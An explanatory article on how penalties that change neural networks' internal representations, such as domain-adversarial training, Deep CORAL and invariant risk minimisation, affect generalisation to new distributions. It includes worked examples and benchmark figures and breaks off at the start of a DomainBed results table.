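# Changing the internal representations of neural networks to improve generalisation to new distributions

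## What a representation is and how generalisation to new data is tested

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples. Given an input such as a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the layer's representation of the input. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so a set of inputs becomes a cloud of points. The distances, angles, directions and spread within the cloud make up the geometry of the representation.

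Networks usually do well on new data from the same source as their training data, but often do much worse on data from other sources. Some methods try to narrow this gap by changing the geometry of the network's internal representations during training. They may add penalties to the training objective, represent separate properties of the input with separate variables, build a restriction into the architecture, or copy the similarities that people perceive between objects. Evaluating these methods requires knowing exactly what they change and how the new data differ from the training data.

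### Encoder, representation and head

A small classifier might label colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels as cat or dog. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A stack of layers, called the encoder, turns these into a vector z of, say, 64 numbers, called the representation. A last layer, called the head, computes the two class scores as Wz + b, where W is a 2 × 64 matrix of weights and b holds two constants. The label is the class with the higher score.

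Because the head is linear, it can only separate cats from dogs with a flat boundary in the 64-dimensional space. The encoder therefore has to map the photographs to points that a flat boundary can separate. Every hidden layer has a representation in this sense, but the word on its own means the vector that feeds the head.

Plain training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the encoder and head together to minimise the average error on the pooled training data. It sets no other condition on z. Two encoders can reach the same training error but arrange points quite differently, and then behave differently on new data.

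A method acts on the representation when it adds a condition on z itself. The commonest form is a regulariser, a term added to the training loss:

total loss = average error + λ · R(z)

Here R measures some property of the representations in a batch of examples, and λ sets how much that property counts. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a penalty of this kind without an error term. They tested models on a guessing game whose rules reverse without notice, so that one wrong answer is enough to infer the new rule for every item. The penalty compares the directions in which a model's hidden state moves when a single property of the game changes, and grows as those directions diverge. After training on this penalty, models made the inference in 43.2% of sessions, up from 16.2%.

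Other interventions change the representation without giving the designer direct control over it. Random cropping and flipping act on the training images. A penalty on the weights, λ‖θ‖² with θ standing for all of them, limits the network as a whole but does not specify where the points should lie. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made such a penalty ten thousand times stronger than its default in one experiment on bird photographs. A gain from cropping is therefore weak evidence about the geometry of the representation, even if that geometry also changed. A bottleneck, a part of the architecture that restricts how much information or what form of it can pass, counts as acting on the representation directly.

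### Four kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. OOD data can arise in very different situations, and success in one may not carry over to another. For example, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications, cites a method that made networks more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

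Generalisation can be tested on a new domain with the same labels. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one drawing style. The standard measure is average accuracy on the domain left out of training. In the medical dataset Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the out-of-distribution test set has 85,054 patches from another hospital. With plain training, Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on unseen patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one.

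Some of that gap may come from the new hospital's slides simply being harder to read. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer, where the data allow it, to compare two networks on the same test set, one trained without the test domain and one trained on a mixture that includes it. They did this for detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Training on the mixture gave 63.3% and training on the ordinary set gave 49.6%, so hard test images cannot explain the difference. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital also varied across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a gain of two or three points from a few runs is weak evidence that a method helps.

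A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not under the distribution shift being studied. To study such features, Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

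Average accuracy can be high here even when a model fails completely on one group. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong, and everything else right, would score 98.8% on data with the training proportions. Plain training reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, although it fitted the training images of every group perfectly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

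All four groups in such a test also occur in training, and only their proportions change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports both measures on Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits. It also tries a harsher test in which the smallest group itself changes, for instance in its mix of bird species. Most of the existing methods it compares then lose notable worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

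**New combinations of known factors.** A factor is an independent property of an input, such as colour, shape or position. Suppose a network trains on red squares, blue squares and red circles, and is then tested on blue circles. It has seen blue shapes and circles before, but never a blue circle. Combinatorial generalisation means correct behaviour on such new combinations, and it is usually measured by accuracy on combinations withheld from training. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) scores image models this way, with one task for shape and another for colour. Combinatorial generalisation is useful in practice because even ten factors with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and few datasets cover them all.

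**New classes.** A network trained to recognise cats and dogs has no output for lorries, so its head can't classify them, but its encoder may still be useful. The standard test is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, discard the head, and train a new linear classifier on the encoder's representations of labelled images from the new classes. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on other images from those classes. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) used linear probes to test a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on classes from the related dataset CIFAR-100.

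A probe is trained on labelled examples from the new distribution, which the tests described above do not allow. It measures what the encoder makes available to a linear classifier, so a network can score well even if its original head would fail badly. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) fitted probes at every layer of 64 networks in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They divided the accuracy at the layer before the output by the accuracy at the best layer. In matched comparisons, networks trained without random crops and flips kept 64.26% of their best OOD accuracy at that layer, against 78.41% for networks trained with them. Late layers had thus lost information that earlier ones made available. A proposed cause is neural collapse, in which the representations of each class tend to shrink to a point late in training.

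### Measures of direction and spread

The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

To measure the spread of a set of representations, we subtract their mean and compute the covariance matrix, which shows how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the representation space, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them. The list of eigenvalues is called the covariance spectrum. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, the representations vary mostly along a few of the available directions.

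The participation ratio condenses the spectrum into one number:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and d when the variance is equal in all d directions (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). Between those extremes, it counts directions but gives little weight to those with little variance. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, whereas the rank of the matrix is 3 because rank counts every non-zero eigenvalue in full.

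Effective dimension is the number of directions that a set of representations substantially uses. The participation ratio is one measure of it. Another is effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after they are divided by their sum. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that effective rank is never smaller than the participation ratio. It can be considerably larger when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues, because entropy is more sensitive to them.

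Both also depend on how much data is used to compute them. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the reciprocal of the measured participation ratio averages about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of sampled units and γ is the true value. With 200 inputs and 1,000 units, a true value of 100 is measured as about 62. Two networks with the same true dimension can therefore appear to differ if they are measured on samples of different sizes. The paper also provides a corrected estimator.

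### Colour and shape in two dimensions

The spectrum does not depend on what the points represent, which matters a great deal for new combinations of factors. Suppose, for example, that an encoder places a red square at (0,0), a blue square at (1,0) and a red circle at (0,1).

If the blue circle is at (1,1), the step from red to blue is (1,0) for both squares and circles, so the two colour directions have a cosine of 1. A colour decoder, meaning a linear classifier for colour, trained only on the squares has its boundary halfway between them, at x = 0.5. The red circle is at x = 0 and the blue circle is at x = 1, so the decoder classifies both correctly without having trained on any circles.

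If the blue circle moves to (0,2), the colour step is still (1,0) among squares but becomes (0,1) among circles, so the cosine between the two steps is 0. Colour is still linearly separable over all four points. A threshold of 1.5 on 2x + y separates the red shapes, with values of 0 and 1, from the blue ones, which both have a value of 2. But the decoder trained on squares uses only x, which is 0 for the blue circle, so it classifies that circle as red.

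Shape decoding still transfers from red to blue items after the same move, so a representation can support transfer for one factor and not for another. The step from square to circle is (0,1) among red items and (−1,2) among blue ones. The cosine between these steps is 0.89, and a shape decoder trained on the red items (threshold y = 0.5) classifies the blue ones correctly.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into two measures in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a study of recordings from monkeys' brains. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear decoder trained on some combinations of factors and tested on others, averaged over the possible splits. For colour, it is 100% in the first layout above and 50% (chance) in the second. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the directions that encode one factor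 under different settings of the others. With two binary factors, there is only one cosine. With k binary factors, each direction is the vector between the mean representations for the factor's two values, with the other k − 1 factors held fixed (*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determined learned representational geometry*, 2024). There is one such direction for every setting of those k − 1 factors.

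Published scores are not always comparable. Bernardi and colleagues did not assume they knew which conditions to pair, so they tried every pairing (24 for eight conditions) and kept the highest average. This can raise the score but never lower it relative to a pairing fixed in advance, which is partly why they judged their results against shuffled data.

Ordinary decoding, with every combination present in training, does not show whether a representation supports generalisation to new combinations. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder trained on all eight digits recovered every one of these splits from the last hidden layer with accuracy close to 100%. Cross-condition generalisation was significantly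 above chance only for odd/even and large/small, the two splits the network had learned to report.

Parallel directions do not guarantee transfer either. If both circles in the first layout are moved one unit to the right, changing the shape also moves a point along the colour direction. The colour steps are still parallel, but the red circle now lies beyond x = 0.5, so the decoder classifies it as blue.

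| Layout | Red circle | Blue circle | Cosine of colour directions | Accuracy on circles, colour decoder trained on squares | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (0,1) | (1,1) | 1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Bent | (0,1) | (0,2) | 0 | 50% | 1.32 |
| Slanted | (1,1) | (2,1) | 1 | 50% | 1.29 |

The participation ratio is highest where transfer works, but only by coincidence. Stretching the parallel layout tenfold along x lowers the ratio to 1.02, yet the decoder, retrained on the stretched squares, still classifies both circles correctly.

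Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how cosine and transfer are related. They train a shape decoder on red items and test it on blue ones, after centring the blue items on their own midpoint, a step that would repair the slanted layout. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the error is about

Φ(−α · d / 2σ)

where α is the cosine, d the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ the spread of blue items along the decoder's direction, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With d equal to 4σ, a cosine of 1 gives an error of 2.3%, a cosine of 0.5 gives 16%, and a cosine of 0 gives 50%. Parallelism helps, then, but well-separated classes can make up for a good deal of misalignment.

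Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* reports that OOD accuracy on its shape and colour tasks tends to rise with the parallelism score. In the language models that Zeng and Wang studied, the hidden state of the game had a parallelism score of only 0.495 in sessions where the models inferred the rule change, but cross-condition generalisation in those sessions was still 85.0%. Perfect alignment seems to be uncommon in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the cosine rose and fell during training and settled well below 1.

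## Penalties that make representations agree across training domains

Plain training ignores which domain each example came from. A network trained on tumour patches from three hospitals could therefore learn to represent each hospital's way of staining slides, and a head that relied on the stain could fail at a fourth hospital. The penalties in this section use each example's domain label. Domain-adversarial training and Deep CORAL push the representations from different domains towards the same distribution. Invariant risk minimisation lets the distributions differ, but requires a single head to be optimal in every domain.

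### The bound behind distribution matching

Suppose a network has labelled images from a source domain and has to classify images from a target domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a given class satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + J

Ordinary training reduces the source error. The divergence d measures how differently the class of classifiers behaves in the two domains. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs in each domain, and d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs. The last term, J, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

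To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves J. On the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

On Camelyon17, a network given plain training had an error 22.9 points higher at the new hospital than at the training hospitals, so ½d and J must add up to at least 22.9 points for that network.

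Only J requires labels from the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues showed that a closely related divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier's error is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. This suggests training the encoder to keep the source error low while making the domains hard to tell apart. However, this method does not control J, which can grow as the encoder changes.

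The bound is also very loose in practice. When d is estimated from m unlabelled examples per domain, the theorem adds a sampling term that depends on m and on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a linear head on a 64-number representation, the VC dimension is 65. With 10,000 images per domain and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 1.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. With a million images per domain, the term is about 0.17. Training the encoder as well makes the class far more flexible, which increases the term. The bound is a reason to try matching, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will work.

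### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a training procedure. They added a second classifier on top of the encoder to predict each example's domain, while the head predicts its label. A training step in their image experiments went as follows.

1. Half of a batch of 128 images came from the source domain with labels, and half from the target domain without labels.
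2. The encoder computed representations for the whole batch. The head predicted labels for the source half, and the domain classifier predicted the domain of every image.
3. The head's weights moved to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier's weights moved to reduce the domain loss.
4. The encoder's weights moved to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

If θ stands for the encoder's weights, μ for the step size, and L_y and L_d for the label and domain losses, the last step is

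θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ)

The minus sign before λ makes the training adversarial. With a plus sign, the encoder would help the domain classifier. Ganin and colleagues implemented the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so the rest of the training can use standard software.

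An untrained domain classifier gives the encoder little useful information, so Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 towards 1. It reached 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

They tested the method on pairs of image datasets that share the same classes but look different. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and MNIST-M blends those digits with patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and GTSRB photographed traffic signs.

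| Source and target | Trained on source only | Domain-adversarial | Trained on labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% |

The method did not help networks trained on MNIST classify SVHN images, where accuracy was about 25% with or without it. Ganin and colleagues found that the two domains were well separated in the representations of a network trained on MNIST, but overlapped much more in those of a network trained on SVHN, even before adaptation. They think the method probably failed because adaptation needs some overlap to begin with.

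Another of their results counts against reading the bound to mean that low divergence is necessary for better transfer. On Amazon product reviews, representations from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, helped classifiers transfer between product types, even though the types were easier to tell apart in these representations than in the raw data. Adding domain-adversarial training on top of the autoencoder reduced the divergence and usually improved accuracy further, though a standard network or a support vector machine still did best on some pairs of product types.

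All these experiments used unlabelled images or text from the test domain, a setting called domain adaptation. If the test domain is unavailable in training, one can apply the same penalty across several training domains, with the domain classifier predicting which of them an example came from. But matching the representations of hospitals A, B and C does not by itself make those of hospital D match. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) discusses an earlier adversarial method for unseen domains. That method's guarantees hold only if the training domains form a cover, meaning that every possible domain has a small divergence from one of them.

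### Matching covariances

Deep CORAL replaces the domain classifier with a formula. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, computed the covariance matrix of a layer's activations separately for a batch of source images and a batch of target images, and penalised the difference:

CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

Here d is the number of activations in the layer, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Suppose a two-dimensional representation has variances of 4 and 1 along its two axes in the source domain, and 1 and 4 in the target domain. The participation ratio is 1.47 in both domains because the spectra are identical, but the CORAL loss is (9 + 9)/16, or 1.125, because the larger variance is along a different axis in each domain.

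The loss doesn't depend on the position of each cloud, since adding a constant to every target representation leaves their covariance unchanged. It also doesn't depend on any aspect of shape beyond the covariance, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. The loss could be zero even if one cloud had two clusters and the other had three.

An encoder can minimise the CORAL loss trivially by mapping every image to the same point. Sun and Saenko therefore added the loss to the classification loss, and set its weight so that the two were roughly equal at the end of training. In this experiment they applied the CORAL loss to the head's output, the 31 class scores, so it affected the encoder only through the head.

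The test used Office, a set of images of 31 kinds of office object from three domains: Amazon product pictures, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Averaged over the six source-target pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. Between the two cameras, it added only 0.2 points in one direction and 0.3 in the other, but accuracy there was already at least 95% without it. From Amazon to webcam, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.4%, while the distance between covariances ended up at least 100 times smaller than without the penalty.

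Ganin and colleagues reported a larger gain on the same pair, from 64.2% to 73.0%. Their baseline without adaptation was also higher, so the difference between the two gains cannot be attributed to the penalties alone.

### How matching can raise the error

The term J in the bound is easy to overlook because a classifier that works well in both domains often exists at the start. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an example in which matching the domains' representations destroys such a classifier. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. Before matching, J is 0 because a classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors in either domain.

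Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the upper half is positive in the source and negative in the target, and the lower half is the reverse. Any label a head gives a point is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so the two error rates always sum to 1. A head with no source error gets every target example wrong. The bound still holds, but J has risen from 0 to 1.

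This example depends on an unlucky encoder. A difference in label proportions causes trouble with any encoder. Suppose that 50% of one domain and 90% of another are positive, and that their representations have identical distributions. Any head must then predict positive at the same rate in both. Call this rate p. The error in a domain is at least the gap between p and the true proportion of positives, because each wrong prediction changes the predicted proportion by only one example. The two error rates therefore sum to at least

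|p − 0.5| + |p − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

If the head is perfect in the first domain, p is 0.5 and its error in the second is at least 40%. No choice of head or encoder avoids this while the match is exact. If the match is loose enough for the rates of positive predictions to differ by 0.1, the minimum error falls to 30%. Zero error in both domains requires the representations to differ enough for the rates to differ by 0.4.

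Zhao and colleagues proved a general version that also covers imperfect matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the label distributions, and D_Z is the same distance between the representations. The inequality applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. For proportions of 50% and 90% with perfect matching, it gives a minimum of only about 0.07, which is weaker than the result of the counting argument. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a similar limit for groups of people. If the groups have different base rates, making their representations harder to distinguish raises the minimum error summed over the groups.

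Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training between the digit datasets MNIST, SVHN and USPS, which have different label proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then drifted down, while source accuracy kept rising. They attributed the fall to the mismatch in labels. Their evidence is at most suggestive, because the plots show the network without adaptation as a flat line, so readers can't see whether its target accuracy also fell during training. Ganin and colleagues had seen target accuracy decline late in training on Office, and the decline was much more apparent when they switched the domain classifier off. Some of the fall that Zhao and colleagues saw may therefore be ordinary overfitting to the source.

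One remedy is to match representations within each class. If positive examples have the same distribution in both domains, and negative examples do too, a head that is perfect in one domain is perfect in the other, whatever the proportion of positives in each. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes this approach and describes ordinary matching as "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. In domain adaptation the target labels are unknown, so a method has to estimate something about them. The problem is easier with several labelled training domains, because the classes are known. The harm from ordinary matching also shows up in the training loss in that setting, because a head that predicts positives at the wrong rate makes errors on labelled examples.

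### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead looked for a representation on which the same head is best in every training domain. For common losses, this means that the average label, given the representation, is the same in every domain. The distribution of representations may still differ between domains, so the condition can hold when one domain has 50% positives and another has 90%, provided the representation determines the label.

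Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. In one training domain σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20.

A least-squares head fitted to X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains. A head fitted to X₂ alone gives it a weight of 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. With both inputs, the best weight on X₂ is 0.909 in one domain and 0.952 in the other. Of these three choices of input, only X₁ alone gives the same useful head in both domains. Plain training on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.94 on X₂ and 0.06 on X₁, because X₂ predicts Y more accurately in these domains. In a new domain where something else sets X₂ to a million, that network's predictions are wrong by about 940,000.

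Distribution matching doesn't solve this problem either. The variance of X₁ differs between the domains, so a penalty on differences in distribution discourages the network from using X₁, the feature it should keep.

As an optimisation problem, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for an encoder Φ and a head w that

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best head for Φ in every training domain e

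R_e is the average error in domain e. Solving this directly is expensive, because checking the condition means training a separate head for every domain each time the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole network, including its final output, and w is a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies the output. The derivative measures whether scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in domain e. If it is zero in every domain, rescaling the output would not reduce the error in any of them.

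### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a set of coloured digits designed to make plain training fail. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Colour is therefore a shortcut feature. A network that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training but 10% in the test domain, while one that uses only the digit can be right 75% of the time in every domain.

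The penalty distinguishes these two networks. Suppose the network that uses colour outputs a score of a for one colour and −a for the other, and the colour agrees with the label with probability p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative in the penalty is a(s − p), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the network's confidence. Training on both domains together without the penalty gives s = 0.85, so a is 1.73. The derivative is then +0.087 in the 80% domain, where the network is too confident, and −0.087 in the 90% domain, where it isn't confident enough. The network that uses the digit has a confidence of 75%, which is correct in both domains, so its derivative is zero in both.

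The squares of these derivatives add up to only 0.015 over the two domains, while the colour network's loss is 0.28 lower than the digit network's. So λ has to exceed about 19 before the digit network has the lower total.

| Network | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
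| Best possible network that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The figures for trained networks are averages over ten runs. IRMv1 closed about nine-tenths of the gap in test accuracy between plain training and a network trained without colour, but its accuracy in the training domains was 16.6 points lower than with plain training. This drop is appropriate here because the lost accuracy came from colour.

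The experiment does not show that IRM is better than within-class matching. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that within-class matching could in principle do equally well on Colored MNIST, because the digit shapes and label proportions are the same in every domain. They expect within-class matching to fail if, for example, the mix of digits changes between domains.

### When invariant risk minimisation fails

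IRM needs the shortcut to vary in strength across the training domains. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports tests on digits with two colours for each of two labels. In one version, each of four domains used a fixed colour for each label. In another, the two colours of each label appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than plain training in any of these tests, while a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. The theory predicts this result if the labels shared no colours, because colour would then determine the label in every training domain, and the best head for colour would be the same in all of them.

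IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the network's output would do better, which is a much weaker test than whether any other head would. A small example shows what the penalty can miss. Let the label y be −1 or 1. A digit reading x₁ agrees with y 90% of the time in every domain, and a colour reading x₂ agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. The network outputs f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and trains on squared error. The penalty in a domain is zero when the average of f² equals the average of f·y.

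The weights a = 0.625 and b = 0.331 meet this condition in both domains. They also meet it for every other strength of the colour shortcut, because the terms that contain the strength cancel. The penalty therefore stays at zero for any value of λ and any number of extra domains of this kind. With these weights, the network's mean squared error in training is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best network that uses only the digit, so training favours the network that uses colour. In a domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the colour network's error rises to 0.76, while the digit network's stays at 0.36.

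The network stays accurate in this small case because the digit has the larger weight and so determines the sign of f. But its confidence still depends on colour, and the penalty was meant to remove that dependence. Solutions of this form exist only when the digit agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, so they would not exist in Colored MNIST, where the two agree 75% of the time.

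*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows more generally that IRMv1 can miss simple invariances of the kind that motivated it, and can do worse than plain training on new domains. These failures are more severe when samples are limited, because the penalty relies on small, hard-to-estimate differences between domains. In the paper's variants of Colored MNIST, the failure was clearer when colour was the stable feature than when the digit was.

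**Labels without noise.** Suppose instead that the digit determines the label exactly, and that the digit and colour readings are each −1 or 1. A network that adds the digit reading to half the colour reading always gets the sign right in the training domains. No other head makes fewer classification errors in any of them, so the IRM condition is satisfied. If a new domain has much stronger colours, with readings of −3 and 3, the colour can outweigh the digit and flip the sign.

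One proposed fix adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how many bits the representation carries. A representation that sums the digit and half the colour takes four values, while the digit alone takes two, so dropping the colour reduces the penalty without adding classification errors. This fix can't help when colour also predicts the label perfectly in every training domain, because colour alone then carries one bit, the same as the digit.

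### How many training domains are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the stable relationship when the data and the network are linear and the training domains are sufficiently varied. Each domain supplies a condition that an unwanted solution has to satisfy, so enough domains leave none. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions, their theorem requires more than

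d − r + d/r

domains. With 100 input dimensions, that is roughly 200 domains for a representation of rank 1, 100 for rank 10 and 50 for rank 50. Random subsets of one dataset do not count as separate domains, since nothing differs between them except chance.

They call this requirement pessimistic, and two domains were enough for Colored MNIST. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that for classification with a linear encoder, the number of training domains needed depends only on the shortcut features, and must exceed their number of dimensions. Otherwise, some combination of shortcuts satisfies the condition in every training domain and achieves a lower error than the stable features alone. Colour in Colored MNIST has one dimension, so two domains suffice by this count. Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals, and differences between hospitals in staining, scanners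 and patients could easily have more than three dimensions. For nonlinear encoders, the same paper shows that a network can come very close to satisfying the condition and still behave like a network trained without the penalty on data far from the training domains.

Dwork, Hu and Shao ask how many training domains any method needs, without assuming a causal structure or a particular penalty. They treat the training domains as random draws from a population of domains, and assume that some classifier in the class has an error of at most τ − α on every domain in that population. The aim is to find a classifier with an error of at most τ on nearly every domain in the population, including those absent from training.

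Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of domains needed grows in proportion to a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, apart from logarithmic factors. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α on one part and above τ on the other. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. When it is large, a classifier can do well on every domain seen so far and badly on the rest, so success in training is weak evidence of success on new domains.

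The dimension is at most a constant times V · log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, and some problems reach that limit. But if all the domains are close to one another under a modified version of Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, the dimension is 1, however flexible the classifiers are. In theory, a very large network can therefore generalise from a few domains, but only if the domains are related in a way that the training data alone may not reveal.

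Their guarantee is for a method that picks the classifier whose worst error over the training domains is lowest, with no penalty on representations. Generalising to new domains therefore doesn't require representations to agree, at least when there are enough training domains and computation is not limited.

Even in the simplest case, showing that a classifier rarely fails on new domains requires more domains than most datasets have. Suppose a classifier is chosen in advance and succeeds on all n randomly drawn domains. To conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 5% of all domains, n has to be at least 59. Success on three domains rules out only failure rates above 63% at the same confidence level. The conclusion is even weaker when the same domains are used to choose the classifier, as they are in training.

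A guarantee of this kind covers new domains from the same population as the training domains. In Colored MNIST, the colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain. Adding more training domains between 80% and 90% would not extend the guarantee to the test domain. IRM is meant for this harder case, but it has to assume that the relationship between the digit and the label stays the same in domains unlike any in training.

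## How these penalties compare with plain training in controlled benchmarks

The papers that introduced these penalties reported gains over plain training, but each used its own datasets, networks and tuning. A reported gain could come from the penalty or from tuning the new method more carefully than plain training. In benchmarks that keep these conditions the same for every method, the gains have mostly been small or absent. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the penalties are weak or because the benchmarks are flawed.

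### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets. Two are artificial, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. Each domain in Rotated MNIST has the digits turned by a different angle. The other five datasets contain photographs and drawings. For example, PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations.

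*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared plain training with eight other methods, including domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and a version of CORAL that matches means as well as covariances. Each domain served once as the test domain, with the networks trained on the rest. For every method and test domain, the study tried 20 random combinations of settings such as the penalty's weight. The whole process was repeated twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. On the five natural datasets, every method fine-tuned the same 50-layer network, ResNet-50, with the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

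The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets under three rules for choosing the settings.

| Method | Chosen on held-back images from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
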